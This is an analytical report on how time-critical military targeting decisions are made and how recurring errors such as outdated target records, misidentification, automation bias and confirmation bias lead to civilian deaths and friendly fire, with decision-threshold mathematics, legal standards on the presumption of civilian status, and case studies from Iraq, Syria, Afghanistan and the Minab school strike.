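# Preventing predictable errors in time-critical military targeting

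## How urgent targeting decisions are made and which errors recur

Time-critical targeting means deciding whether to attack when there is too little time for the normal full review. A warship's crew may have seconds to judge an approaching aircraft, a drone crew a few minutes to judge a truck, and a headquarters two or three days to clear a list of buildings before an offensive begins. A wrong decision can lead to a false engagement, which is an attack on a person, object or aircraft that was not a lawful and intended target, such as a family car, a hospital or a friendly jet. It can also lead to a missed engagement, which is a failure to act against a real threat or lawful target that leaves the people the attack would have protected in danger.

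Over the past twenty years, military analysts, lawyers and journalists have analysed a large number of false engagements. Many had ordinary causes, such as an outdated file, a shape on a screen that looked like a weapon, or a warning that reached one crew but not another. The same causes recur from war to war, which makes prevention possible. Preventive measures include expiry dates on target records, second opinions on the intelligence, radio equipment that recognises friendly aircraft, and limits on what a weapon may do on its own.

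Nearly all the public evidence comes from the United States. *"Mistakes" in War* (Hathaway and Khan, 2024) examines more than 1,300 of the Pentagon's own assessments of reported civilian casualties, which Khan, a reporter, obtained by suing for them. Few other armed forces have released comparable records. This report therefore relies on American records to describe a wider problem, but they provide no basis for ranking countries by their conduct.

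### Planned strikes, sudden targets and air defence

American doctrine calls a planned strike "deliberate", and every check applies to it. Waldman and Paradis (2022), in *The Biden Administration Faces a Reckoning Decades in the Making*, report that under the Pentagon's targeting manual planners have up to ten days to choose and vet a target and typically need at least 24 hours. A "dynamic" strike is aimed at a target that appears too suddenly for this process, such as a missile launcher that drives out of a shed. The staff then asks the same questions in shortened form, within hours or minutes. Sometimes no military lawyer can take part, although lawyers must have had a say in how the command approves such strikes.

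The manual does not cover self-defence strikes. Troops who face a hostile act, or what they take for hostile intent, may call for fire at once, and sometimes a slower response would come too late. Near Deir al-Zour in Syria in 2018, 40 American special operators fought off 500 attackers overnight without taking any casualties, largely because aircraft struck when they called. A year later at Baghuz, also in Syria, Syrian allies under attack reported that no civilians were in the area. An American ground commander relied on their report and had a jet drop three 500-pound bombs, which killed dozens of women and children.

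An Air Force officer told the New York Times that self-defence accounted for about 80 percent of US sorties against the Islamic State by late 2018, so an exceptional procedure had become the usual one. *U.S. Department of Defense Civilian Casualty Policies and Procedures* (McNerney, Tarini and colleagues, 2022), a RAND study that Congress required, notes that such strikes may lack an intelligence package, a planned choice of weapon and an estimate of the harm to civilians.

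Air defence crews have the least time to decide, because the target's speed sets the limit. An aircraft at 250 metres per second, roughly an airliner's cruising speed, covers 50 kilometres in 200 seconds. A ballistic missile at 1,500 metres per second covers the same distance in 33 seconds, and the defender's own missile needs part of that time to reach it. Commanders therefore make most of the decision beforehand, by setting rules for which radar tracks count as hostile and which area a battery defends, and the crew applies those rules to what appears on the screen. The people most likely to be killed by mistake also differ, since they are more often friendly aircrew and airline passengers than people on the ground.

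These categories overlap. Officers had selected four buildings in Tabqa, Syria, long before they meant to strike them. They held the targets back until allied troops were approaching the town in March 2017, gave them a final review on 16 March and struck two days later. These were formally planned strikes, but the evidence had aged during the delay, and for one of the buildings, a supposed headquarters, it consisted of a single report from October 2016.

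### One decision, from detection to assessment

Suppose a drone over a contested town shows men loading long objects into a pickup truck beside a walled yard. Friendly troops are two kilometres away. American doctrine divides what follows into find, fix, track, target, engage and assess.

The drone's pilot and sensor operator see the truck first. Imagery analysts, often at a different base, watch the same video and tell the crew what they think it shows. Intelligence staff look for other information about the location, such as an intercepted call, an informant's report, or an entry in the target database.

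The next step is positive identification, the level of certainty about a target's identity that the rules require before an attack. Staff can identify a target by what it is, using a uniform, a type of vehicle or intelligence that links a truck to an armed group. Troops can also identify a target by conduct, because someone is shooting or seems about to. Conduct is less reliable, since the men in the yard, for example, could be loading mortar tubes or drainpipes. Joint and Coalition Operational Analysis' *Reducing and Mitigating Civilian Casualties* (2013), a lessons paper for the US Joint Staff, traces many mistakes to self-defence cases in which troops inferred hostile intent from behaviour such as digging beside a road or failing to stop at a checkpoint.

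Meanwhile the truck drives off, and the crew has to keep track of it. *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (Lewis and Ilachinski, 2022), a study from the American research organisation CNA, describes how a surveillance team following a correctly identified combatant can start following a civilian instead without noticing, an error it calls misassociation. The team then applies correct intelligence about the combatant to the civilian.

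If the identification holds, a targeteer, the specialist who matches weapons to targets, checks the location against the no-strike list. This list covers protected sites, such as hospitals and schools, that forces may not attack without special review. The targeteer also prepares a collateral-damage estimate, a forecast of the harm that a given weapon at a given aim point would do to civilians and their property. Waldman and Paradis describe a kind of points system in which planners use computer models, historical data and field tests to assign values to different sorts of expected harm. As the points add up, the target moves to a higher level, which requires stricter precautions and eventually a more senior officer's approval. The system is designed to keep the risk of collateral damage below 10 percent, or below 1 percent where critical infrastructure is in danger.

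That number is less reliable than it looks. Lewis and Ilachinski point out that the estimate describes a single moment, that the model behind it assumes steady daily routines, which war disrupts, and that nobody recalibrates the model against the results of real strikes. Staff can also adjust a plan until it produces the estimate they need. Before a strike on a car-bomb factory in Hawija, Iraq, in June 2015, targeteers spent hours reworking the plan to lower the estimate to a level that made the target "executable", as the Air Force's chief of targets later told investigators. They forecast no civilian deaths. The bombs set off the explosives inside, and as many as 70 civilians died in a district where the planners did not know displaced families were living.

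A military lawyer (a judge advocate in US forces) advises on whether the target is lawful and whether the expected civilian harm would be excessive relative to the military gain. The decision belongs to a commander, the target engagement authority, whose rank depends on the estimated harm. A strike can go ahead despite objections raised at this stage. In March 2016 the coalition was considering a strike on a suspected chemical-weapons site in West Mosul, where surveillance video had shown ten children playing. Staff classed the children as passing through and reasoned that a night attack would spare them. One participant in the validation meeting disagreed because local customs about where children may play suggested to her that they lived in or beside the compound. The coalition struck the site anyway, and New York Times reporters who later visited it found that the strike had killed 21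 civilians.

A controller passes the location to an aircrew, who must find the same truck through their own sensors before they release a weapon. Someone may walk into the target area between release and impact. Drone operators often zoom in during the last moments, which makes a person approaching the target harder to spot, so crews in Afghanistan learned to switch to a wider view before committing to a strike.

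After the attack, analysts study the video to judge whether the weapon had the intended effect. Under a rule the Pentagon tightened in 2019, they also assess damage outside the target. If a pilot, an aid group or a relative reports dead civilians, a small staff called a civilian casualty cell compares the report with strike logs and footage. It rates the report "credible" if the strike more likely than not harmed civilians. In a deliberate strike, separate offices handle these stages over days and have some chance to catch each other's mistakes. With the truck, a handful of people may have to do everything up to the attack while the truck is still in view.

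### What the law requires

The main legal duties appear in Additional Protocol I of 1977 to the Geneva Conventions. People who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. They must also take all feasible precautions in choosing weapons and methods to avoid, or at least minimize, civilian harm. They must call off the attack if it becomes clear that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. If doubt remains about whether a person is a civilian, they must treat that person as one. A similar presumption covers houses, schools and places of worship.

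The United States has signed but not ratified the protocol, though it accepts much of it as binding custom. The Pentagon long held in its law-of-war manual that there was no presumption of civilian status. It changed that passage in July 2023, and commanders must now presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise.

"Feasible" means practicable in the circumstances of the moment, so a platoon leader under fire is required to check less than a headquarters with a week to decide. Urgency reduces the number of checks a commander can make, but those that remain feasible are still required. Looking at a second camera feed or asking a neighbouring unit may take less than a minute. Under the Red Cross commentary on the protocol, which is stricter in tone, even slight doubt obliges a commander to call for more information. Neither text gives a numerical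 threshold for the certainty required.

An honest mistake is not in itself a war crime. Hathaway and Khan argue that a reckless mistake can be, because several international courts have found criminal intent in people who knowingly took the risk. They also argue that a state may breach its own obligations if it sees the same failure recur and does not change the system, even when no individual has committed a crime.

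### The errors that recur

The same few kinds of error appear again and again in the case files and in research on how people use machines:

- An outdated record. Among the Tabqa targets was a supposed weapons factory; the intelligence on it was ten and 28 months old and showed that the building had been a bakery. (An old record is also at issue in the strike on a school in Minab, Iran.)
- A misread sensor image. In Ramadi, Iraq, in November 2015, observers saw a fighter drag an "unknown heavy object" into a building, and a later review concluded that it was a child.
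- Confirmation bias, or reading new evidence as support for what one already believes. A task force hunting for an explosives factory north of Raqqa took white bags for ammonium nitrate and the flash of its first strike for proof, at what was more likely a cotton gin.
- Undetected civilians. Staff decided that civilians had stopped using a hospital in Mosul and removed it from a restricted list; the strike killed at least four.
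- An unnoticed equipment failure, such as the faults in identification equipment that figured in the cruiser USS Gettysburg's shootdown of an American fighter in 2024.
- Broken communication. In Uruzgan, Afghanistan, in February 2010, imagery analysts told a drone crew that there were children in a convoy, and the ground force that was deciding whether to strike never learned of it, according to CNA (2018).
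- Automation bias, or relying on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants. In Iraq in April 2003 a Patriot air-defence system classified a US Navy jet as a ballistic missile, and the operator cleared the battery to fire without examining the track.
- Algorithm aversion, or rejecting a machine's output when following it would have been right. A radar operator who has sat through a night of false alarms, for example, may dismiss the one that is real.

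The example of algorithm aversion is invented because the casualty files cover attacks that took place, and when someone wrongly overrules a machine's warning, usually no attack follows. Evidence on that error has to come from experiments and exercises.

Real incidents tend to combine several errors. In the Patriot case, an early-warning aircraft had already reported the jet as friendly, but the battery's system had not linked that report to its own track, and the operator had not been following the available information. Within seconds of the order to switch to operating mode, the system fired automatically and killed the pilot. Small Wars Journal lists fatigue, poor planning and failed equipment among the factors that contributed to an American gunship's destruction of a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015.

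The Uruzgan strike is more unsettling because the people involved had more time than they believed. The drone crew watched the vehicles for about three and a half hours, during which the occupants stopped to pray and the convoy moved away to about 12 kilometres from the American troops. The crew kept describing the convoy to those troops in more threatening terms than the trained analysts used. Larry Lewis, the CNA analyst behind much of this research, described what appears to be the same strike in PBS's *How negligence, systemic issues lead to civilian casualties from U.S. airstrikes*. He said special forces knew that enemy fighters were somewhere along a certain compass bearing, looked along it with a drone and settled on the nearest thing they found, which was three civilian vehicles. From then on, they expected an attack from those vehicles.

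An error is predictable when investigators know its cause and the condition under which that cause operates, and have seen the error happen repeatedly. Shootings at checkpoints meet all three criteria. In the first half of 2005, American troops in Iraq caused more than 500 civilian casualties when they fired on drivers and others who seemed to threaten a checkpoint or convoy. The cause was that drivers missed or misunderstood the warnings; Lewis and Ilachinski mention a green warning laser that civilians read as a signal to proceed. The condition was dust and poor visibility, sometimes with a checkpoint just around a bend. Changes to procedure in mid-2005 sharply reduced these casualties. Eight years later, Joint and Coalition Operational Analysis noted that the lessons did not appear to have reached Afghanistan.

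Families hide indoors when there is fighting in the street, and a targeting procedure can allow for that even when nobody knows which house they are in. In March 2017 an air strike on two snipers on a roof in Mosul's al-Jadida district brought down the building and killed at least 101 civilians sheltering on the lower floors. The Pentagon's investigators concluded that the commander did not know about the civilians and could not have predicted their presence, and that nobody had known about the explosives stored inside. Officers often say that nobody could have foreseen a particular tragedy, and that may be true of this one house. But four months earlier another strike in Iraq, also aimed at two fighters, had levelled a home and killed eight members of a family hiding in it.

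### How much each cause contributes

CNA's analysts sort accidental civilian harm into two groups. In misidentification, the force attacks civilians in the belief that they are the enemy. In collateral damage, the force attacks a genuine target but harms people nearby, most often because nobody knew they were there or because the weapon's effects spread further than expected. CNA's *Emerging Technologies and Civilian Harm Mitigation* divides the same incidents into 12 pathways. The two-way division matters most in practice, because a more accurate bomb does not protect civilians whom the crew has mistaken for the enemy.

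Between 2006 and 2008, commanders in Afghanistan introduced measures to reduce civilian harm, but the number of incidents still rose. They had assumed that nearly all of the harm was collateral damage, and learned only later that in about half the incidents the target itself was civilian.

| Source | Sample and period | Misidentification | Undetected civilians |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNA; Lewis and Ilachinski | US-caused harm in Afghanistan, within a collection of about 2,000 incidents from several wars since the early 2000s | About half | Named as a leading form of collateral damage |
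| Hathaway and Khan, Pentagon files | Just over 200 "credible" cases among more than 1,300 assessments; Iraq and Syria, September 2014 to January 2018 | 4% of cases | About a fifth of cases |
| Hathaway and Khan, sites visited | Incidents that New York Times reporters checked on the ground, including 60 "credible" ones, from the same air war | 17% of incidents | 37% of credible cases |
| McNerney and colleagues | More than 3,000 documents, of which they analysed a random sample, and over 80 interviews; mainly Afghanistan, Iraq and Syria; research completed in February 2021 | Studied how the Pentagon assesses harm, not shares by cause | Same |

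The percentages for Iraq and Syria come from the New York Times's analysis of the files, which Hathaway and Khan cite. Cases in which civilians went undetected made up an even larger share of casualties than of incidents, accounting for nearly three-quarters of all deaths and injuries at the visited sites.

Part of the gap between half and 4 percent must come from differences between the wars. In Afghanistan, ground troops made many of the fatal judgments while face to face with people they found suspicious, whereas the campaign against the Islamic State consisted largely of air strikes, many of them on buildings. But part of the gap surely also depends on who was in a position to notice the error. When a crew kills civilians it believes to be fighters, the result looks like a successful strike on video, so nobody has a reason to file a report. A civilian who walks into view after the weapon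 has left the aircraft is much harder to miss. Such cases made up more than half of those the Pentagon accepted, but only 10 percent of the casualties it acknowledged.

McNerney and colleagues cite a comparison from Afghanistan in 2010 in which assessments from aerial video had missed civilian casualties in 19 of the 21 cases where investigators on the ground found them. The Joint Staff's 2018 review of strikes from 2015 to 2017 concluded that the positive identification process had sufficient guidance and did not add to the risk of civilian casualties. Two members of the study group dissented in a footnote, which Nuhanovic Foundation's *Pentagon review of civilian casualties resulting from United States operations* highlights. They held that misidentification was a main cause of civilian casualties and that an interview-based study would rarely detect it, because interviewees generally do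 not know that they misidentified anyone.

The higher figures also have weaknesses. The reporters' sites were not a random sample, and places with survivors to interview and rubble to photograph may over-represent the worst strikes. The Afghan "half" rests largely on one line of research. The 2013 Joint Staff paper calls misidentification the primary cause in Afghanistan and credits a joint study from August 2010. Lewis wrote or co-wrote that paper and both CNA papers, and he co-wrote the RAND study, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. Four percent looks like a minimum, and half looks like a fair estimate for the war in Afghanistan at a time when troops on the ground were doing much of the shooting.

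Friendly fire is easier to count because an army knows which of its own troops were killed. In the major combat phase of the 2003 Iraq war, 19 of 109 American casualties, or 17 percent, came from American weapons, according to CNA. The causes again often included misidentification and crews not knowing where their own forces were.

None of these counts includes missed engagements. Forces don't conduct a casualty assessment for a threat that nobody attacked, and if it later kills someone, the death is attributed to the enemy. The public record can therefore show how often forces fired when they should have held back, but it contains almost no information about failures to fire when an attack was warranted.

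## Error rates, certainty thresholds and the cost of waiting

Most safeguards affect both false and missed engagements. A stricter rule for opening fire usually spares some civilians and lets some real attackers through, so whoever writes the rule needs to estimate how often each would happen. The estimate starts from three rates. The hit rate is the share of real threats that a sensor or an analyst flags as hostile. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless objects that get the same flag. The base rate is the share of all objects in view that are hostile.

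### What a hostile label is worth

Suppose that 2 percent of the tracks on an air-defence screen are hostile, and that the identification system has a hit rate of 95 percent and a false-alarm rate of 5 percent. Of 10,000 tracks, 200 are hostile, and the system flags 190 of them. It also flags 490 of the 9,800 harmless ones. The operator therefore sees 680 hostile labels, of which 190, or about 28 percent, are correct. With b for the base rate, h for the hit rate and f for the false-alarm rate, the general formula is:

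P(hostile, given a flag) = hb / (hb + f(1 − b))

If half the tracks were hostile, 95 percent of the same equipment's flags would be correct. In the original example, a missing flag is much more reliable than a flag, since only 10 of the 9,320 unflagged tracks are hostile.

Patriot batteries in Iraq in 2003 faced a far lower base rate. The Defense Science Board (2005), a Pentagon advisory panel, counted nine engagements of enemy ballistic missiles in 30 days, during which coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. A system with the rates above, judging each sortie once, would have produced about 2,050 false labels and eight or nine correct ones. The real equipment did much better, but Patriots still fired on friendly aircraft in two incidents and killed three aircrew. Those incidents made up 18 percent of the 11 total engagements, a fratricide rate that the U.S. Army Research Laboratory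 called unacceptable. According to the board, the batteries ran largely automatically and operators were trained to trust the software. That approach made sense for a heavy missile attack, in which many tracks are hostile, but was poorly suited to a war with so few enemy missiles.

When real threats are rare, false alarms also wear down the people who monitor them. *The Threat Detection System That Cried Wolf* (Cazares, 2017) describes a cargo scanner that catches 90 percent of bombs and falsely flags 5 percent of harmless items. If about one item in a hundred is a bomb, only 15 percent of the scanner's alarms are real. Developers judge the scanner to be good by its detection and false-alarm rates, but operators find that most of its alarms are false and may start to ignore them. In 1987, an Iraqi jet attacked an American warship off Bahrain, killing 37 sailors. Someone aboard had switched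 off an audible radar alarm because the beeping was a nuisance, and the operator was looking away when the screen showed the jet approaching. Few other missed engagements have been publicly explained.

### The threshold for engaging

A 28 percent chance of hostility may or may not justify an attack, depending on what each mistake would cost. Let p be the probability that the object is hostile, C_F the cost of a false engagement and C_M the cost of a missed one, and let correct decisions cost nothing. Attacking is a mistake only if the object is harmless, so its expected cost is (1 − p)C_F. Holding fire is a mistake only if the object is hostile, so its expected cost is pC_M. Attacking has the lower expected cost when pC_M is greater than (1 − p)C_F, which rearranges to:

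p > C_F / (C_F + C_M)

The costs in this table are invented, but they show how widely the threshold can vary.

| Situation | C_F | C_M | Engage only above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible missile closing on a ship; it could be a friendly two-seat jet | 10 | 100 | 9% |
| Possible attacker closing on a ship; it could be an airliner | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| Suspicious vehicle parked in a residential street, with a drone overhead | 100 | 5 | 95% |

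Under the rule, a 28 percent probability is high enough to justify firing in the first case but not in the other two. The parked vehicle has a high threshold because the force can probably find it again tomorrow, so missing it today does little harm. If the crew believes that the vehicle is about to launch a rocket at a town, C_M rises and the threshold drops, even though nobody has learned anything new about whose vehicle it is. A claim of urgency can therefore loosen the standard of identification, which is one reason to be wary when most strikes are carried out as self-defence.

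*Bayesian Sensor Fusion for Minimum-Cost I.D. Declaration* (Ralston, 1999) works through an air-defence example with four imaginary sources of identification: a coded radio query, a sensor that recognises aircraft types, a visual sighting and a shared data network. Their readings can combine into 54 patterns. For each pattern, the paper calculates a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often a hostile aircraft would produce that pattern than a friendly one would. Multiplying the prior odds that the aircraft is hostile by this ratio gives the new odds.

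When nine in ten aircraft were friendly and mislabelling a friend carried a heavy penalty, the system labelled a pattern "hostile" only if its ratio exceeded 81, which corresponds to a 90 percent probability that the aircraft was an enemy. It gave that label to 0.06 percent of friendly aircraft, but only 13 percent of enemy ones. It labelled most of the other enemy aircraft "unknown-assume enemy", a category that does not normally lead to an engagement.

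Ralston then raised the friendly share to 99 percent, as might happen after several days of a successful air campaign, and no pattern justified the hostile label any more. Even if all four sources point to an enemy, the likelihood ratio in this example is 270, which raises the probability of a hostile from 1 percent to 73 percent, below the required 90 percent. A crew could therefore be right to fire on that pattern on the first day of a war but not a week later.

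Engineers can measure sensor performance, at least in principle, but they can't measure the harm each type of error causes, which Ralston expected to remain partly a matter of command judgment. *Fundamental Laws of Binary Classification* (2022) notes that base rates and these harms are hard to determine, and that one can simply set the likelihood threshold to 1. Designers may be tempted to do so to avoid the question, but that default assumes that half of all objects are hostile and that both errors are equally bad. No air-defence commander in the 2003 Iraq war could have defended that assumption.

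Another method, the Neyman–Pearson test, needs no base rate. The designer sets a maximum tolerable false-alarm rate, and the test detects as many threats as possible within it. *Detecting a target with quantum entanglement* (2020) recommends it for military detection because missing an enemy plane can do much more damage than a false alarm. That is true if the alarm only sends a crew to its stations, but it may be false if the alarm launches a missile. Limiting the rate also does not limit the number of victims, since 1 percent of 41,000 friendly sorties is 410. When Ralston limited both kinds of misidentification to 1 percent, the imaginary system gave no identification in a large share of cases.

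### When another look is worth the delay

A crew that is unsure can often look again. Another look is worth the delay when it is expected to reduce the harm from errors by more than the harm the delay causes.

Suppose a track has a 28 percent chance of being hostile, and that wrongly firing and wrongly holding fire each carry a loss of 100. If the crew has to decide now, it should hold fire, with an expected loss of 28. If it can wait, it can run a second check that has the same 95 and 5 percent rates but does not share the first one's faults. About 30 percent of the time, the second check also flags the track. The probability of hostility then rises to 88 percent and the crew fires, with a 12 percent chance of being wrong. In the other 70 percent of cases, the probability falls to 2 percent and the crew holds fire. The expected loss across both outcomes is 5, so the second check reduces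 it by 23. The crew should run the check if the expected loss from the delay is less than that.

Waiting is risky mostly because the force may lose its chance to strike or defend itself in the meantime. While a crew spends ten seconds looking, an airliner at cruising speed comes 2.5 kilometres closer, and a ballistic missile may come 15 kilometres closer. If the crew can no longer intercept the missile afterwards, the better information is useless. Watching a parked vehicle for ten more minutes usually adds little risk, especially if a drone can follow it when it leaves. The crew should therefore be more certain before striking a parked vehicle, and they have more opportunity to become so. A force can prepare in advance to make waiting less risky, for example by keeping a second drone available so that losing sight of a truck matters less.

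An extra look is useful only if its result could change the decision. The drone crew at Uruzgan had hours to look, but their confirmation bias made much of that time useless as a safeguard. Repeated looks through the same camera may also repeat the same mistake, and then the second flag adds much less than it does in the example.

### How people trade accuracy for speed

Psychologists also describe hurried decisions in terms of a threshold, though people don't consciously calculate it. In the dominant model, a person accumulates evidence for each option and commits once the total for one of them is high enough. *Core body temperature speeds up temporal processing and choice behavior under deadlines* explains this model with the example of soldiers on duty. Accepting a lower total leads to a faster decision, but because the evidence is noisy, the wrong option is more likely to reach that total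 by chance. *The samplr package* summarises analyses in which changes in the required total account for most of the trade-off between speed and accuracy, and changes in how fast people gather evidence account for less.

*Time pressure changes how people explore and respond to uncertainty* fitted such a model to the choices of 99 people. Under time pressure, they required less evidence (a medium-sized effect of half a standard deviation) and accumulated it faster. *Time pressure and reward value's influence on visual search performance and behavior* reviews experiments on searching images, including X-ray screening, and finds that people are less accurate under time pressure. An order may require near certainty, but a crew with thirty seconds left may act on less without noticing that it has lowered its standard.

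Fear can lower the amount of evidence people need to conclude that they are in danger. *Under Threat, Weaker Evidence Is Required to Reach Undesirable Conclusions* gives the example of someone in a dark alley who hears a champagne cork pop and takes it for a gunshot. That mistake is sensible if the person can only run away, but it is dangerous if they have a rifle. In *Neural Dynamics of Shooting Decisions and the Switch from Freeze to Fight*, participants had to shoot if an opponent drew a gun and hold fire if the opponent drew a phone. Under threat of an electric shock, they shot armed opponents faster and more accurately. In the larger of the two studies, they also shot more opponents holding phones, but the smaller study did not show this increase.

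*Emotional, physiological, biochemical, and behavioral responses to acute stress and uncertainty* (Cantelon, Navarro and colleagues, 2024) describes a later experiment in which 79 soldiers had to tell friend from enemy by camouflage patterns in virtual reality. Some patterns were blended until they were almost indistinguishable. The threat of a shock changed the soldiers' decision times and confidence, but not their ability to tell friend from enemy or their bias towards shooting. Every error brought a shock, whether the soldier had shot a friend or spared an enemy, so the threat gave them little reason to favour shooting or holding fire. The shock belt, whose strength the soldiers had helped to set, also probably frightened them less than an ambush would. There is stronger evidence that time pressure lowers the standard of certainty for firing than that fear does.

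Errors are common in these tasks even without special pressure. In the simulations in *Heart rate of fire*, participants fired in 26 of 125 scenarios that contained nobody they should have shot. In *Prior Mental Fatigue Impairs Marksmanship Decision Performance*, soldiers fired in 40 percent of the cases in which they should have held back, whether or not they were mentally tired. Most targets in that exercise called for a shot, and the paper links the errors to the repetitive firing. Training of this kind accustoms people to a proportion of valid targets that they may never meet on patrol.

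### How tempo multiplies rare faults

A procedure that rarely fails can still produce a wrongful attack on most days if a force uses it often enough. If one target record in 1,000 is wrong and a force strikes 1,000 targets in a day, the chance that every record is right is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37 percent, so the chance of at least one wrong strike is about 63 percent. At 100 targets a day, that chance would be just under 10 percent. To keep the risk below 5 percent on a 1,000-target day, the force would need an error rate of about one in 20,000.

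This calculation assumes that the errors are independent and that nobody catches a wrong record before the attack. Later checks lower the chance of a wrong strike. If errors share a cause, such as one outdated map that corrupted ten records at once, days with wrong strikes become rarer, but each of them brings several.

The Defense Science Board made the same argument about Patriot. With some 60 batteries and 41,000 friendly sorties, there were millions of opportunities to observe a friendly aircraft, so even a very unlikely failure could kill somebody. A faster tempo is now an explicit aim. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which carries a Bloomberg report, the American military's targeting doctrine was revised in April 2026, and the military now expects artificial intelligence to shorten the time from detection to attack and to "increase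 the tempo of operations". If a force doubles its daily targets and keeps the same error rate per target, it should expect twice as many wrong strikes. A commander who wants more speed without more wrong strikes has to cut the error rate in proportion.

### Why costs cannot settle the matter

The 9 percent threshold in the first row of the table is troubling because a track at that level is about ten times more likely to be a friendly jet than a missile. A navy might accept that risk for its own aircrew. But the same formula would also justify bombing a man who is almost certainly a farmer, if failing to strike a real target would do enough harm. The law forbids direct attacks on civilians whatever the military gain, and it requires the attacker to have a real basis for believing that the target is military. Schmitt and Schauss (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, find general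 agreement that speculation is not enough.

The attacker sets the value of C_F, and the civilians at risk have no say in it. If the value is too low, nearly any attack will satisfy the formula. An article in Just Security on proportionality, the rule against excessive civilian harm, warns that commanders may undervalue civilian lives without realising it, particularly if the civilians support the enemy. It suggests ordering forces not to attack in borderline cases.

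The legal scholar Adil Haque, whose work Schmitt and Schauss discuss, argues that killing an innocent person is morally worse than sparing a dangerous person who may later kill one, so the two deaths should not count equally. A defender of the formula can partly answer this objection by giving C_F a much larger weight. But no finite weight will produce an absolute prohibition, because a large enough C_M can always outweigh it. For attacks that might hit civilians, it is sensible to let the law set a minimum level of certainty and to use the formula only to demand more. However, a crew that waits to reach that minimum will sometimes lose its ship.

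### How much certainty the law demands

The delegates who negotiated the treaty rule on doubt in the 1970s set no threshold for how much doubt it requires. They rejected an Australian proposal to count a person as a civilian until "otherwise established", and a Belgian and British proposal to end the presumption of civilian status once there were reasonable grounds to expect a hostile act. Governments have since interpreted the rule in different ways. The British manual gives people the benefit of the doubt only if the doubt is "substantial", and adds that the rule does not override a commander's duty to protect the troops.

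In *The Presumption of Civilian Status in Cases of Doubt* (Articles of War, 2025), Radončić and Stanley-Ryan mention one state whose manual protects a person until its forces are sure the person is not a civilian, and another that weighs the remaining doubt against the consequences of not attacking. They conclude that the presumption is generally accepted as customary law and does not require absolute certainty, but that little else about it is settled.

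The 2023 US Department of Defense (DoD) manual allows an attack despite some doubt if the commander decides in good faith on the available information and takes feasible steps to verify the target. Michael Schmitt welcomes this in Articles of War's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (2023). He relies on the Galić judgment, in which the Yugoslavia tribunal asked whether it was reasonable, in the attacker's circumstances, to believe that the target was a combatant. A former combat soldier and military lawyer, writing in the same series, complains that the manual sets no precise standard for overcoming the presumption that a target is civilian. A Lawfare article replies to such worries that forces already use a presumption on the battlefield in some circumstances.

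Scholars have proposed three main ways to fill the gap. Geoffrey Corn borrows from American rules on police searches. Reasonable suspicion would be enough to attack enemy soldiers and equipment. Attacking objects that normally serve civilians would require probable cause, and attacking civilians who seem to have joined the fighting would require a preponderance of evidence (more likely than not). Attacks on unconventional targets away from active hostilities would need clear and convincing proof. These tiers are easy to teach, and they partly reflect base rates, since a tank in the enemy's lines is very likely an enemy tank. They help less when the dispute is over whether a blurred shape is a tank.

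Haque starts from a fixed minimum called reasonable belief. The evidence that the person is a lawful target must clearly outweigh the evidence against, and it must be solid enough to support a belief. Above that minimum, the less harm a soldier would prevent by attacking, the more certain the soldier must be. If three armed men seem about to attack a much larger number of people, reasonable belief is enough. If they threaten about three people, the soldier must be reasonably confident. If they pose no immediate threat, the soldier must be reasonably convinced that they are insurgents.

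Schmitt and Schauss prefer a sliding scale on which a more valuable target justifies more uncertainty. In their formula, the value of the intended effect times the probability of achieving it must exceed the value of the unintended harm times its probability. For an attack on one person, the chance that the weapon kills is the same on both sides and cancels out. If the target's death would certainly bring the intended effect, the formula reduces to the threshold rule from earlier in this section, with the target's value as C_M and the harm to a misidentified civilian as C_F. Otherwise, it also discounts the target's value, for instance if the group could replace a dead leader within days. Schmitt and Schauss warn against using the formula mechanically, because nobody can calculate these values, and they leave it to commanders to judge when the certainty is sufficient.

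Their account probably describes commanders' thinking more accurately than Corn's or Haque's. As a safeguard it is the weakest of the three, because it relaxes the standard for the most valuable targets, which are also the ones staff most want to believe they have found. Haque's minimum would limit that effect, as American policies stricter than the law sometimes do. Rules of engagement in Iraq and Afghanistan defined positive identification as "reasonable certainty", and a 2013 policy for counterterrorism strikes outside active war zones required "near certainty" about the target and about the absence of harm to civilians.

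All these standards depend on someone having a doubt. An analysis in Just Security of the 2026 strike on the school in Minab points out that an elementary school in session is not an ambiguous case and falls under the presumption of civilian status. But if the target file lists such a building as military and nobody questions the file, the people who approve the strike may have no doubt.

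## Keeping target records correct and current

Analysts compile most files on fixed targets long before a war. When planners later have a few days to clear hundreds of them, they can quickly see whether a file is complete, but not whether it still matches the building. Most of the work of preventing errors from outdated files therefore has to happen before planners are under time pressure.

### How a building becomes a target

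American intelligence agencies keep records of foreign military sites in the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB). The Pentagon intends to replace it with MARS, a platform that uses artificial intelligence, according to Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*. When an analyst finds something of military interest in a satellite image or a report, they open a record with an identification number, the site's location, a code for its function (such as naval base or ammunition depot) and references to the evidence. A large base may have one record for the whole compound and others for individual buildings.

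When a command prepares for war, its staff search these records for sites whose loss would serve the commander's aims, a stage American doctrine calls target development. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* notes that the joint targeting manual requires staff to review all available intelligence and confirm what the site is now, rather than simply accept the code in the database.

Specialists then measure the building's coordinates by comparing images taken from different angles. This gives them its height and position, usually to within a few metres. These measurements establish only where the building is, so a cruise missile will fly just as accurately to one that has changed hands.

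The targeteer also checks the no-strike list. Each command keeps its own list, using information from intelligence agencies, other government departments and sometimes aid groups that send in the locations of their hospitals. Software plots the listed sites around the aim point. A listed site at the aim point triggers the special review, and a nearby one is included in the collateral-damage estimate.

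A search of the no-strike list can find only the sites on it. If the target database records a school as a barracks and the no-strike list omits it, the building passes both checks. Just Security notes that at Minab, a legal review based on the old classification would not have exposed the error either.

### The school at Minab

The Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school stood in Minab, in southern Iran, next to a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces. Its building was once part of the base. Satellite images from 2013 show a single compound, but by 2016 a fence separated the two and the school had its own entrance. Just Security adds that the watchtowers had been removed, three public entrances opened, a sports field painted on the asphalt and the walls decorated in blue and pink. The school also had its own website, according to a Reuters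 investigation cited by Air Force Times.

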